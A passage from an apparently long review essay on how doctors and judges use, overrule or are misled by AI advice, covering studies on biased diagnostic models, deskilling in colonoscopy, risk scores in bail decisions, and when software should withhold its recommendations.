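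The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure (nine, according to Healthcare Dive). For each patient, they judged the likelihood of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Without AI, they were correct about 73% of the time. In other cases, they also saw an AI model's rating of each cause. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

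A reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Predictions from the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance.

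The 11.3-point drop is measured against the clinicians' own unaided work, so they did worse with that advice than with none. The explanations seem to have helped a little when the model was sound but done little when it was biased, which is when doctors need them most.

For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and has nothing to do with pneumonia. This was a clue, but a doctor who sees a coloured patch over the ribs has to work out that the bones indicate the patient's age and that the model has used age as a shortcut. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. "Rated high because the patient is over 80" would be much easier to reject, if the software could produce such a sentence reliably. Sánchez warns that many explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction,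 and that two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways.

Berz proposes that doctors may sometimes have a duty to follow a system if it shows, in terms they can use, why it made a recommendation. A heatmap like Jabbour's should not be enough to create that duty. A hospital would first have to test whether its doctors could use the explanations to catch mistakes.

Both teams used written cases, and doctors may be more careful with a patient in the room. A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, offers some reassurance. Its researchers tested whether a computer could distinguish doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and the computer did little better than chance. The two sets of notes also showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper goes too far in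 calling this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot had written. If the chatbot was usually right, its advice and the doctors' own conclusions would look much the same, and a doctor who copied a wrong diagnosis in one case out of 50 would barely change the overall pattern.

### Rejecting good advice

People who see AI advice often make the opposite error and reject advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and the cadets were apparently no more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

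Seeing software fail can put people off it even when it performs well overall. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast how well business students would do, using information from their applications. They reported that participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. A teacher who remembers the software being badly wrong about one pupil might likewise dismiss its later warnings.

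Doctors may also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which half of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4 while working through difficult written cases. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first diagnosis, but they may also have written poor prompts. The trial did not test either explanation, so it is weak evidence that doctors resist correct advice.

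These results complicate attempts to protect human judgement by making people suspicious of AI. A judge who ignored the software under the imaginary parole law would be completely independent of it but would make twice as many mistakes. Training that taught doctors only to distrust AI could reduce the harm from planted errors and still leave patients worse off, because the doctors would also reject more of its correct advice.

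### Do doctors lose skills they stop using?

Doctors can catch AI's mistakes only if they can still do the work without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

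*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and 22.4% after.

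The comparison was not randomised, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes that the patients differed and that it is unclear how the centres chose who would be examined without AI. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection rather than lowered it. A more serious problem is that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. If they had started to hurry, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill.

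The fall may also matter less than it appears, because the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These serious findings were too rare for the study to rule out a change, but it found no evidence that doctors had begun to miss them.

Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

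| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after they stopped using it as they had before they started, so the AI had neither taught them nor made them worse. The experienced doctors' performance didn't change significantly in any phase.

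The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers tested them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors go back to working alone. That would help doctors who move to a clinic without AI, but not patients examined on a day when the system breaks down. The Norwegian study also did not count the smallest polyps, where a decline might have occurred. It was small enough that it could have missed a real change, since its results for experienced doctors would still fit a fall from 28% to about 23%.

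Okumura and colleagues compared rooms with and without AI at one Japanese hospital over three years, analysing 4,712 patients. They report in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) that adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors naturally improve over such a long period, which could hide a decline caused by the AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, raises a different worry, that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Doctors in the rooms without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of doctors in the rooms with it. If distraction explained the whole difference, doctors using AI would have missed more than half of the cancers in front of them, which is hard to believe. It seems at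 least as likely that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, but distraction is a serious enough possibility for another hospital to test by assigning patients at random.

Some skills may not be worth saving. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He told a conference that, twenty years later, they seldom need to because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications.

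Chehade's example is reassuring about treatment but less so about oversight. A surgeon can do without an old technique if a new one does the same job, but a doctor who checks an AI's answers needs to be able to recognise a wrong one. Being able to diagnose without the AI remains useful for that, however good the AI becomes.

### When the final say is only formal

Susienka expected that judges with the power to override software would feel pressure to conform to it. The experiments partly support her. Jabbour's clinicians were free to ignore the biased models, but their accuracy still fell. Keeping software in an advisory role therefore takes more than telling doctors they have the final say. They also need to be able to form their own view, and disagreeing with the software must not be much harder for them than agreeing.

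How strongly advice steers people depends partly on the task. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can easily check its output, such as a marked spot on a scan. Checking a fluent diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this idea directly, and even simple marks carry risks, since the British readers missed cancers that were left unmarked. But the idea fits legal work well. A judge can look up a citation in a minute but can check a recommended four-year sentence only by working through the whole case.

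The timing of advice matters too, and both early and late advice probably carry risks. Someone who sees the software's answer first may anchor on it, while someone who has already decided may stick to a wrong answer and reject a correction. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrive while the doctor is still questioning the patient, and also reports signs of over-reliance. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, studies disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, so giving doctors more time may not be enough if they still see the answer first.

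Expertise offers some protection against being swayed by AI advice, as the mammogram readers showed. Experienced admissions officers also did not clearly follow small differences in an applicant's score. But hospitals and courts often give AI advice to the people least able to resist it, such as a junior doctor on a night shift.

The evidence therefore doesn't support excluding AI from every decision in which it might influence someone. An experienced radiologist who reads a scan before looking at the software's mark can still judge for herself. A new magistrate who sees a suggested sentence of four years before reading any of the evidence is much less able to do so, even though the law gives him the same freedom to disagree.

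## Does human power to overrule AI improve outcomes?

A doctor who thinks independently of the software may still be wrong more often than the software is. Her power to overrule the software helps patients only if she overrules it mainly when it is wrong. Psychologists were comparing experts' judgements with the results of formulas long before anyone called the formulas AI, and the experts were seldom more accurate.

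### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would break parole. In "clinical" prediction, an expert judges the case. In "statistical" prediction, a clerk enters a few recorded facts into a formula, which may simply add up points. The formulas did as well as the experts or better in nearly every study.

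Meehl wrote in 1986 that no other controversy in social science had produced so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction as this one". *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. The two did about equally well in the rest, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper.

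*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, explains why either a judge or a formula might predict more accurately. A formula uses only recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. A judge also sees unrecorded facts, such as a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo. But tiredness and misleading impressions add noise to the judge's predictions, whereas the formula treats the same facts the same way every time. If both use the recorded facts equally well, the judge is more accurate only when the unrecorded facts add more accuracy than the noise takes away.

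The usual defence of experts rests on U, and Meehl himself gave the classic example. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But broken legs are rare and obvious, while a parole judge sees many things that are common and hard to interpret, such as a prisoner who won't meet her eye. If she treats each of them as a broken leg, she will overrule the formula far too often. Defenders of experts therefore need evidence that the experts' extra facts improve their predictions.

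### Can doctors tell identical patients apart?

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, devised a way to look for that evidence. They group patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart, then check whether the doctor can.

Suppose 100 patients with internal bleeding have identical records. Any algorithm that reads only those records must give them all the same score, but 40 of them need urgent treatment. A doctor examines all 100 and admits 50, including 32 who need treatment. She sends home the other 50, including eight who need it. If she had picked 50 patients at random, she would have admitted only about 20 of the 40 serious cases, so she almost certainly noticed something outside the record, perhaps how pale they looked.

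In this example, her judgement also improves the predictions. The algorithm alone can do no better than predict a 40% risk for every patient. A common measure of error is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the patient needed treatment, 0 if not). The algorithm's error is (0.4 × 0.6²) + (0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.24. If the hospital instead predicts 64% for the patients she admitted (32 out of 50 needed treatment) and 16% for those she sent home (8 out of 50), the error falls to about 0.18.

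Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this result using covariance, which measures how much two things vary together. Of the patients, 32% both needed treatment and were admitted by her, compared with the 20% expected by chance (0.5 × 0.4), so the covariance is 0.12. Their theorem guarantees that using her decisions in this way reduces the error by at least four times the square of the covariance. Here that minimum is 4 × 0.12² = 0.058, which accounts for the entire fall from 0.24. If the covariance were zero, her opinion would add nothing and the hospital could ignore it for these patients.

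Patients seldom have identical records, so the framework uses a looser definition. A group S counts as indistinguishable if no algorithm f in a chosen family can usefully predict the outcome Y within it. In symbols, |Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within S for every f in the family, where α is a small number. The choice of family matters a great deal, because a doctor may have predictive information that every simple formula lacks but that a larger model gets from the nurses' notes.

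Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. They could consult the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. About 42% of the patients had a serious outcome, meaning that they needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days or had to return to hospital after being sent home. The researchers compared the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score:

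| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The rule with the most correct decisions is also the most dangerous. Of 1,000 such patients, about 420 would be serious cases. That rule, which admits only patients who score above 7, would send about 113 of those 420 home, while the doctors would send home about four. Counting correct decisions treats an unnecessary night in hospital as equal to a missed haemorrhage. It is fairer to compare the doctors with the cautious rule of admitting everyone who scores above 1, which missed only slightly more serious cases than the doctors did and admitted fewer people.

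The doctors still knew something that the score left out. Patients with identical entries for all nine facts formed 669 groups, most of them too small to analyse. Alur and colleagues therefore sorted the patients into seven larger groups that no decision tree with at most three questions in a row could usefully divide. In a fresh sample of 724 patients, the doctors' decisions still correlated with the outcomes within those groups. But adding their judgement for all patients reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

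Using the doctors selectively looked more promising. One policy let the algorithm decide for six of the groups, covering 86% of patients, and left the remaining group to the doctors. Per 1,000 patients, its results imply about 136 fewer unnecessary admissions than under the doctors alone, but about ten more serious cases sent home. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use because it caught 97.4% of serious cases, below the minimum of 99% expected under guidelines. Whether avoiding 136 unnecessary admissions justifies missing ten more serious cases is a value judgement.

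These results are good evidence for asking doctors for their opinion, but weaker evidence for letting them overrule the software. The framework treats the doctor's opinion as one more input, and a rule fixed in advance determines when to use it and how much weight to give it. A doctor with the final say decides in each case how much weight her own opinion gets, and she may misjudge it.

### People and AI together

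Many experiments have measured how well people use their power to overrule AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

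On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (*g*), which is a substantial gain. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, did better alone, so using only the stronger one would have given better results on average.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, letting a person decide lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as when a doctor decides whether to admit a patient or a judge sets bail. Combinations did better at open-ended work such as writing, although their gain there over the better of the person and the AI could be due to chance.

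One team tested people on three tasks, with the same kind of participants, the same interface and an equally accurate AI each time. In identifying birds from pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, better than either alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

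Simple arithmetic may also explain part of the difference. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the person is right on 61% of the bird pictures that only one of them gets right, but on only 31% of such hotel reviews. Someone who habitually prefers their own answer will therefore gain accuracy on the bird pictures and lose it on the reviews, even if they cannot tell when to trust themselves.

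Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored far below the model alone is an example of this shortfall.

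Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helps people, but not whether people should have been involved. Those 171 may also come from unusual experiments, since researchers are probably more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well. Choosing the better of the human and the AI after seeing the results also makes the comparison slightly too harsh on the human-AI team, because a lucky score can decide which one counts as better. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size that was found in two different sets of studies.

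Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. A radiology department, for example, might let software measure a tumour while the doctor asks about symptoms. People also gained more from generative AI when it came with explanations, although explanations made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are only correlations, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. The automated method is also new, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the data may contain undetected errors.

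### Judges and risk scores

Researchers cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they cannot fully count a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge detains 30 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 she releases commit new crimes. Releasing those 14 was a mistake, and so was detaining anyone who would not have committed a crime. Nobody knows how many of the 30 that includes, so her total could be anything from 14 to 44. Software that would have released ten of the 30 is just as hard to assess, because nobody knows what those ten would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

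Researchers can observe missed court dates only among people whom judges release. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, partly overcame this problem in a study of bail in New York City, where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. The researchers took the people released by lenient judges, had software choose which of them to detain, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. Their simulations suggested that software could have reduced missed court dates by about a quarter without detaining more people, or detained about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates.

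That study compared software with judges, but did not test what happens when judges see the software's advice and can reject it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied such a court in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), also by comparing judges who receive similar cases. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their departures from its advice were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. So some judges do see broken legs, but a rule that gives every judge the same freedom also lets the other 90% overrule the algorithm.

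A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to judges. Judges there must decide whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In a randomly selected half, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation for or against cash bail.

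Randomisation solves much of the selective labels problem, because both halves should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a promise. With 1,000 cases in each half, each should contain about N such people, where N is unknown.

1. Without the score, suppose the judge demands bail from 250 people, and 150 of those released offend. The remaining N − 150 potential offenders must be among the 250. So the judge demanded bail needlessly from 250 − (N − 150) = 400 − N people, and made 150 + 400 − N = 550 − N mistakes in all.
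2. With the score, suppose the judge demands bail from 260 people, and 140 of those released offend. The needless demands are 260 − (N − 140) = 400 − N, and the total is 540 − N.
3. The score has therefore prevented ten mistakes, whatever N is.

In the real trial, the score did not detectably reduce the judge's mistakes, and it hardly changed the judge's decisions. Those decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (76%) when the judge saw it and in 659 of 943 (70%) when the judge did not. The share of people who had to post cash bail was about a quarter either way. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge released the person on a promise in 162 of 335 cases, almost half.

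Those departures seem to have been sensible. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results the tool could have produced alone, and found that it would have made more mistakes than the judge about both missed court dates and new violent crime, especially by requiring cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model in the judge's place would also have done worse.

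The Wisconsin and New York results are compatible because the tools differ. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine facts. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite compared people who went on to fail with people who didn't. In such pairs, pretrial tools like the Assessment gave the higher score to the person who failed only 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a judge could do much better. The recommendation also depends on how much risk local officials will accept. If they set the limit too low, the tool will recommend bail too often even when its predictions are good.

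Judges may also depart from a risk score because they think a sentence should depend on more than risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges there gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no reliable sign that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. A test of prediction would count this leniency as error, even when judges are lenient because they think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old, not because they misjudge the risk.

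From this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges overrule them so often. Judges in these courts often rejected the score, although critics of COMPAS had feared that judges would obey it. The evidence is still too limited to say how many of these rejections helped.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

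The gap between AI and people is now much wider in diagnosis than in bail. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor does. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could use textbooks and online references scored 36%. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

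Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the simulation in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The doctor or the AI starts with a few sentences about the patient. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the patient's real doctors never ran a particular test, the model makes up a plausible result. Another model marks the diagnosis from one to five, and a four or five counts as correct. Physicians checked 508 of the answers about patients and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

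In that version the physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that only 21 physicians took part and that they had to work without textbooks or colleagues. In the newer study, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them, which was still 47 points below the AI. The study did not test teams of specialists, who would usually handle cases this unusual.

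The study is strong evidence that AI can choose good questions and combine the answers better than a generalist working alone. Earlier tests presented all the facts at once, which made them much less like medical practice. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King of Microsoft in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

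A simulated patient is still a file, however, which removes the experts' main advantage. The doctors could not see that a woman was grey and sweating, or notice her glance at her husband before she answered a question about alcohol. If such a clue was in the file, somebody had already recognised its importance and written it down. In the terms of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study compares how well doctors and AI use X and leaves out nearly all of U. The AI also avoids some difficulties, since real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and lie.

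Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, from April, in which researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of real patients already treated at a Boston emergency department. The model made a diagnosis at three points, from first arrival to admission, and matched or often beat the doctors. The patients were not chosen as difficult cases for a journal, so this result makes it harder to dismiss Microsoft's as a product of unusual cases.

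A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee that the patient benefits. It has to arrive in time and change the treatment, and the patient has to take the medicine. The simulation measured none of this. It also didn't test doctors who could see the AI's answer and overrule it, so it can't show how much worse the results would be if doctors had the final say. It does suggest that doctors should rarely overrule such a system. If their mistakes on the emergency cases were unrelated to the AI's, the doctor would be right in just 18% of the cases where only one of the two was right.

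Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will talk to the system and doctors will assess them independently. The doctors will again be able to use what they see. The study would be even more useful if another group of doctors could see the AI's answer while assessing patients.

### The price of a human final say

The price of the final say, in accuracy, is the AI's score alone minus the score of people who can overrule it. Three of the experiments give very different prices:

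| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Price of the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | −17 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Diagnosing difficult written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% | 16 points |

Giving people the final say can make decisions more accurate. It did so in the task involving birds, where people were better than the AI to begin with, and probably did for bail in Dane County too. This is most likely where the software is crude or where people can see important facts that nobody has recorded. As software improves, letting people overrule it will tend to help accuracy less, or harm it more, unless people also get better at knowing when to do so.

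When overruling AI makes outcomes worse, patients and defendants bear the harm, so the reason for allowing it has to be one that they, or the public, could accept. Some overrides only appear to make outcomes worse. When the judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants, the score's accuracy at predicting crime was the wrong standard for judging their decisions. Predictive accuracy is also the wrong standard for judging a doctor who overrules a treatment ranking because her patient dreads the side effects. Where a decision depends on values, people should keep the final say even if the software predicts far better.

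For bail and parole, the public's claim to decisions that an official can defend openly may justify a small loss of accuracy, but hardly a large one, because each extra mistake may keep a harmless person in a cell or release someone who goes on to attack a stranger. The case for human control is weakest for purely factual questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Few patients would accept a 16-percentage-point lower chance of a correct answer in order to get it from a human, though any who would should be free to do so.

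Another possible reason to give doctors the final say is that they could catch errors when the software fails. Suppose their having the final say leads to two extra mistakes in every 100 cases, or 240 a year in a hospital with 12,000 cases. If a faulty update then caused 500 wrong diagnoses and doctors caught 300 of them, the final say would have prevented more mistakes than it caused that year. But the doctors who saw predictions from biased models became less accurate than they had been unaided, so a hospital should not assume that its own doctors would catch 300. It could test them by planting errors in practice cases and counting how many they correct.

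## When should an AI system withhold its advice?

A hospital can give doctors the final say and still withhold the software's advice for some patients. If doctors diagnose infants better without the software, the hospital can switch it off for infants and keep it on for everyone else. Penn wanted to exclude software on moral and political grounds, but the usual reason for withholding its advice only in certain cases is that this leads to better decisions.

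### Rules built into the software

Algorithmic resignation puts the rules for when nobody may use a system into the system itself. A memo asking doctors to ignore the score for infants would not count, because a busy doctor can forget a memo. Software that displays no score for anyone under two would. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, give several grounds for such rules:

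- **Performance.** The software may meet a kind of case that was missing from its training data, or its prediction may be very uncertain.
- **Law.** A company in the EU may have to block an output so that its staff do not end up making solely automated decisions. A chatbot might offer general legal information but refuse questions that come close to legal advice.
- **Human engagement.** An organisation may want people to do certain work themselves. A law firm could allow ChatGPT for internal research but not for advising clients.

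Whether an AI system should withhold its advice may also depend on the user. Bhatt and Sargeant suggest that junior doctors may benefit more from assistance than senior ones, although seeing a prediction might correct a senior doctor's overconfidence. But in the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most. A hospital therefore needs to know how often the advice is wrong before deciding that juniors should see more of it.

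Bhatt and Sargeant also use "resignation" for milder measures, such as adding a warning or requiring an extra click before the advice appears. This definition is too broad, because a doctor who sees a warning beside a prediction can still read the prediction. They also list financial and reputational benefits, but they did not test whether organisations obtain them.

### When silence reduces mistakes

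Suppose a hospital sorts its cases into classes and compares how often doctors make mistakes in each class when they work alone and when they see the software's advice. If the choice for one class does not affect the others, the hospital should minimise its total mistakes by withholding advice in the classes where doctors make fewer mistakes alone.

Take 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. Doctors alone err on 10% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. With advice, they err on 5% of the easy cases and 32% of the hard ones.

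| Policy | Mistakes in 800 easy cases | Mistakes in 200 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advise | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Always advise | 40 | 64 | 104 |
| Advise only on easy cases | 40 | 40 | 80 |

A hospital that compared only the totals for the first two policies would conclude that advice prevents 16 mistakes and switch it on for everyone, missing the chance to prevent another 24.

The rule compares doctors alone with doctors who see advice, so the software's accuracy is not enough to decide whether to show the advice. Suppose that in the hard cases the software is wrong 40% of the time, doctors alone are wrong 20% of the time, and doctors who see the software's answer adopt it 60% of the time, whether or not it is right. Their error rate with advice is then (0.6 × 40%) + (0.4 × 20%) = 32%, as in the example. If the doctors could tell when the software was right, the same software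 might help them. The hospital therefore has to test the software with its doctors, for instance by showing the advice in a random half of the cases in each class.

The software also has to recognise hard cases in advance. Suppose it withholds advice in only 150 of the 200 hard cases, and wrongly withholds it in 100 of the easy ones. If the misclassified cases are otherwise typical, the total number of errors rises from 80 to 91 (35 + 10 + 30 + 16), which is still better than always advising. If errors in hard cases are more serious, the hospital should give them more weight, which strengthens the case for withholding advice.

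Selective advice still leads to avoidable mistakes if software could safely decide the easy cases alone. If doctors adopt its answer 60% of the time in those cases too, their 5% error rate implies that the software alone is wrong in about 1.7% of them, or 13 out of 800. Letting it decide the easy cases and leaving the hard ones to doctors would produce about 53 mistakes instead of 80.

### When people fear overruling the software

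Someone who interprets advice correctly and cares only about the outcome should never do worse for having received it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* shows mathematically how advice can still do harm if people pay a personal price for mistakes they make against a recommendation. Applied to a judge who must detain or release a defendant, the model works like this:

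1. The designer chooses when the software will recommend detention and when it will recommend release.
2. The judge sees the recommendation, adds private information, such as how the defendant answered questions, and estimates the probability *p* that the defendant will offend or fail to return.
3. Detaining someone harmless has a cost *c*₁, and releasing someone who offends or disappears has a cost *c*₂. The judge should release the defendant if *p* is at most *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).
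4. If the software recommended detention, a release that goes wrong also costs the judge an amount *Δ* in criticism or regret. The judge now releases the defendant only if *p* is at most *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *Δ*).

If all three costs equal 1, the judge should release anyone whose risk is 50% or less, but a recommendation to detain lowers that limit to 33%. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 40%, even after considering the recommendation, stays in jail because the judge fears blame.

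Decision-makers probably face more pressure to be cautious than to take risks. If a judge releases someone against advice and that person attacks a stranger, the mistake becomes widely known, but a needless detention stays hidden. The same imbalance may lead doctors to order unnecessary tests.

The more judges fear overruling the software, the less they use what they learned in the courtroom. In the model, in extreme cases, every way of recommending detention or release leads to worse decisions than giving no recommendation. The designer can make the software recommend detention less often, or add a neutral "don't know", which signals that the case is borderline without giving the judge a recommendation to overrule. The article cites a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that can give this answer.

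A numerical risk score can create the same fear if judges treat anything above 50% as a recommendation to detain. Scores of 49% and 51% provide almost the same evidence, but only the second exposes the judge to blame. Hiding both removes the fear and deprives the judge of very little information. Hiding a score of 5% or 95% would deprive the judge of much more. The designer should therefore withhold scores in a narrow band around 50%, and widen the band only while the benefit outweighs the lost information.

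This strategic withholding makes sense only where judges fear overruling the software. A judge with no such fear would do slightly worse without the hidden scores. Judges in Dane County often rejected the tool's advice, so the fear there was probably weak. The model can't be used to estimate how strong the fear is elsewhere, because it proves only what could happen and does not measure *Δ* in any court.

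### Can software learn when to advise?

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, looked for a way to identify when advice helps. They began with data from an earlier experiment in which people estimated a defendant's risk, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then change their own. In 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's own estimate less accurate in 32% of those cases, or about one in nine overall.

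Noti and Chen then recruited 1,096 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Each participant read descriptions of 50 real American defendants and estimated, first without help, how likely each defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. The groups differed in when participants saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

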